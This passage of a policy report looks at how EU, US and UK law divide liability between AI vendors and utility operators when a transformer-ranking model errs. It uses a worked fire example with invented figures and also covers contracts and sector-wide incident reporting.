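A court can presume a defect or a causal link if an injured resident shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The resident may also gain access to evidence about the training data that the utility could not obtain when it bought the software.

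The directive also extends liability to updates, as Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) notes. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when it sold the product. If the manufacturer still controls the software, that defence fails when the defect comes from an update or from the lack of one needed to keep the product safe. A vendor that controls a model and lets it become dangerously out of date could therefore be liable, although courts would have to decide when a model needs retraining to stay safe.

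Much of the damage from the fire falls outside these rules. The amounts here are invented:

| Loss | Amount | Covered by the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Resident's injury and lost earnings | €40,000 | Yes |
| Her private car | €15,000 | Yes |
| Bakery's ovens and stock | €120,000 | No, because the bakery uses them only for business |
| Bakery's lost sales | €60,000 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
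| Utility's transformer and repair work | €90,000 | No, because the utility is not a natural person |

The resident could claim €55,000, or 17% of the total. The bakery would have to sue under national law, and the utility would depend mainly on its contract with the vendor. The thousands of people who spent a cold night without electricity but suffered no injury or damage could claim nothing under the directive.

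### The operator's duty in American and British regulation

No US federal statute divides responsibility for AI errors as the AI Act does. The closest equivalent was the Department of Homeland Security's *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, published in November 2024. It recommended separate tasks for cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society and the public sector. The framework was voluntary, and the presidential order behind the advisory board that helped write it was revoked in January 2025. A utility could still copy the framework's division of tasks into a contract, but a court could not enforce the framework itself as law.

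State laws on large AI developers would not help the resident either. California's 2025 law, for example, deals with catastrophic risks from the most powerful general models, and a system that ranks transformers is far below its threshold.

Sector rules are stricter, and they generally hold the operator responsible whatever tool it used. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the companies that own and run the high-voltage grid. Those companies cannot avoid a penalty just by showing that an outside vendor made the forecast. The transformer in the example supplies a town, so it would normally belong to the local distribution network, which state utility commissions regulate. Drinking-water law also holds the water utility responsible. The federal lead-pipe rule, for example, requires the utility itself to check a model's predictions.

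Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. The guidance applies alongside energy companies' existing duties and does not create a separate liability for AI vendors.

Holding the operator responsible leaves open who within the company should answer for the error. A participant in the CSET workshop described AI risk as a "hot potato" that senior executives pass to one another. In the transformer case, the asset manager might assume the IT department had checked the data, while the IT department assumed the vendor had. CSET recommends that companies clearly assign responsibility for AI risk. The person responsible for data gaps would also need the authority to send a crew to read nameplates.

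### Control of the network and knowledge of the data

Making the operator responsible is practical because the operator controls the equipment. It can inspect a transformer, keep a spare or ignore the ranking in a district with bad records. The public can also hold one organisation to account without having to work out which of four companies made the mistake. But operators often cannot inspect the training data, and a penalty cannot make them correct a gap they cannot find.

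Vendors know more than their customers about the training data, and they see problems that recur among those customers. If a vendor's data contain no examples of a certain transformer type, the vendor can find this out with a simple count that costs perhaps €5,000. If 40 utilities each had to test for the gap themselves at €20,000, they would spend €800,000 in total, and those with few failures might still miss it. But vendors don't control how customers use their products. A vendor can't easily know that a town's records went missing in 1998 or that a utility has stopped its inspections.

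The two positions conflict less if responsibility depends on the type of data. The vendor is best placed to answer for gaps in the training data and for failing to disclose known problems, while the operator is best placed to answer for its own register and for how much it relies on the output. The transformer case needs both rules, because the utility entered the false dates and the vendor knew that such dates cause errors in its model's output. The AI Act divides responsibility in roughly this way for high-risk systems. Its main weakness is its scope, because the draft guidelines exclude the maintenance and forecasting models for which this division would be most useful.

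Shared responsibility can also weaken everyone's incentive to check. If the vendor and the operator each expect the other to check the dates, neither may do it. To prevent this, somebody has to assign each check to a named party before the system goes into use.

### What a contract can settle

A contract can assign the checks in more detail than a statute can. The utility could promise to mark unknown dates as unknown, and the vendor to warn it when too many transformers share a date. The vendor could also guarantee an error rate within the region of validity, report problems found at other utilities, and pay for specified losses if it breaks these promises. Such a contract needs no new legislation, applies to systems that are not high-risk, and can cover the utility's own €90,000 loss, which the directive leaves out.

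For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a written agreement between the vendor and the companies that supply its models, tools or components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The agreement could help a vendor obtain facts about the training data from its model developer, but it does not give the utility the same right.

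Bargaining power is the main problem. A vendor with many customers may offer only standard terms, which often limit its liability to the fees paid. If the utility pays €30,000 a year and the contract limits liability to one year's fees, the vendor would cover a third of the €90,000 loss. Small utilities have the least power to negotiate a higher limit.

A contract also binds only those who sign it, and the bakery has no say in how the utility and vendor divide their liability. The Product Liability Directive gives injured people some protection, because a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to them.

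### Learning from other operators' incidents

Sector-wide incident reporting could find errors that look like bad luck to a single utility. Suppose 30 utilities use the same ranking software and all have some placeholder dates in their records. Each utility has a 10% chance in any year of tracing a transformer failure to those dates. A utility working alone would take ten years on average to discover the problem. If all 30 share what they find, there is a 96% chance that at least one will warn the others within the first year.

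Infrastructure sectors already have organisations for sharing information about cyber threats. CSET recommends using them for AI security as well, but it found no clear channel for AI safety problems, such as a model that fails without being attacked. It suggests that the sectors consider a central body to analyse both. Such a body could also notice when a problem in electricity registers resembles one in water registers, a similarity that separate regulators would probably miss.

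But operators and vendors have a strong reason not to report. A utility that admits it entered 1,400 false dates gives the bakery's lawyers evidence of negligence, and a vendor that reports a known weakness helps injured people prove a defect. Confidential reports would reduce this legal risk, but they could also keep the resident from learning why the transformer burned. One compromise would be to share the technical cause with every operator while letting courts order disclosure of the underlying records. Utilities would still take a legal risk by investigating a failure thoroughly, because doing so creates records that a court can demand.
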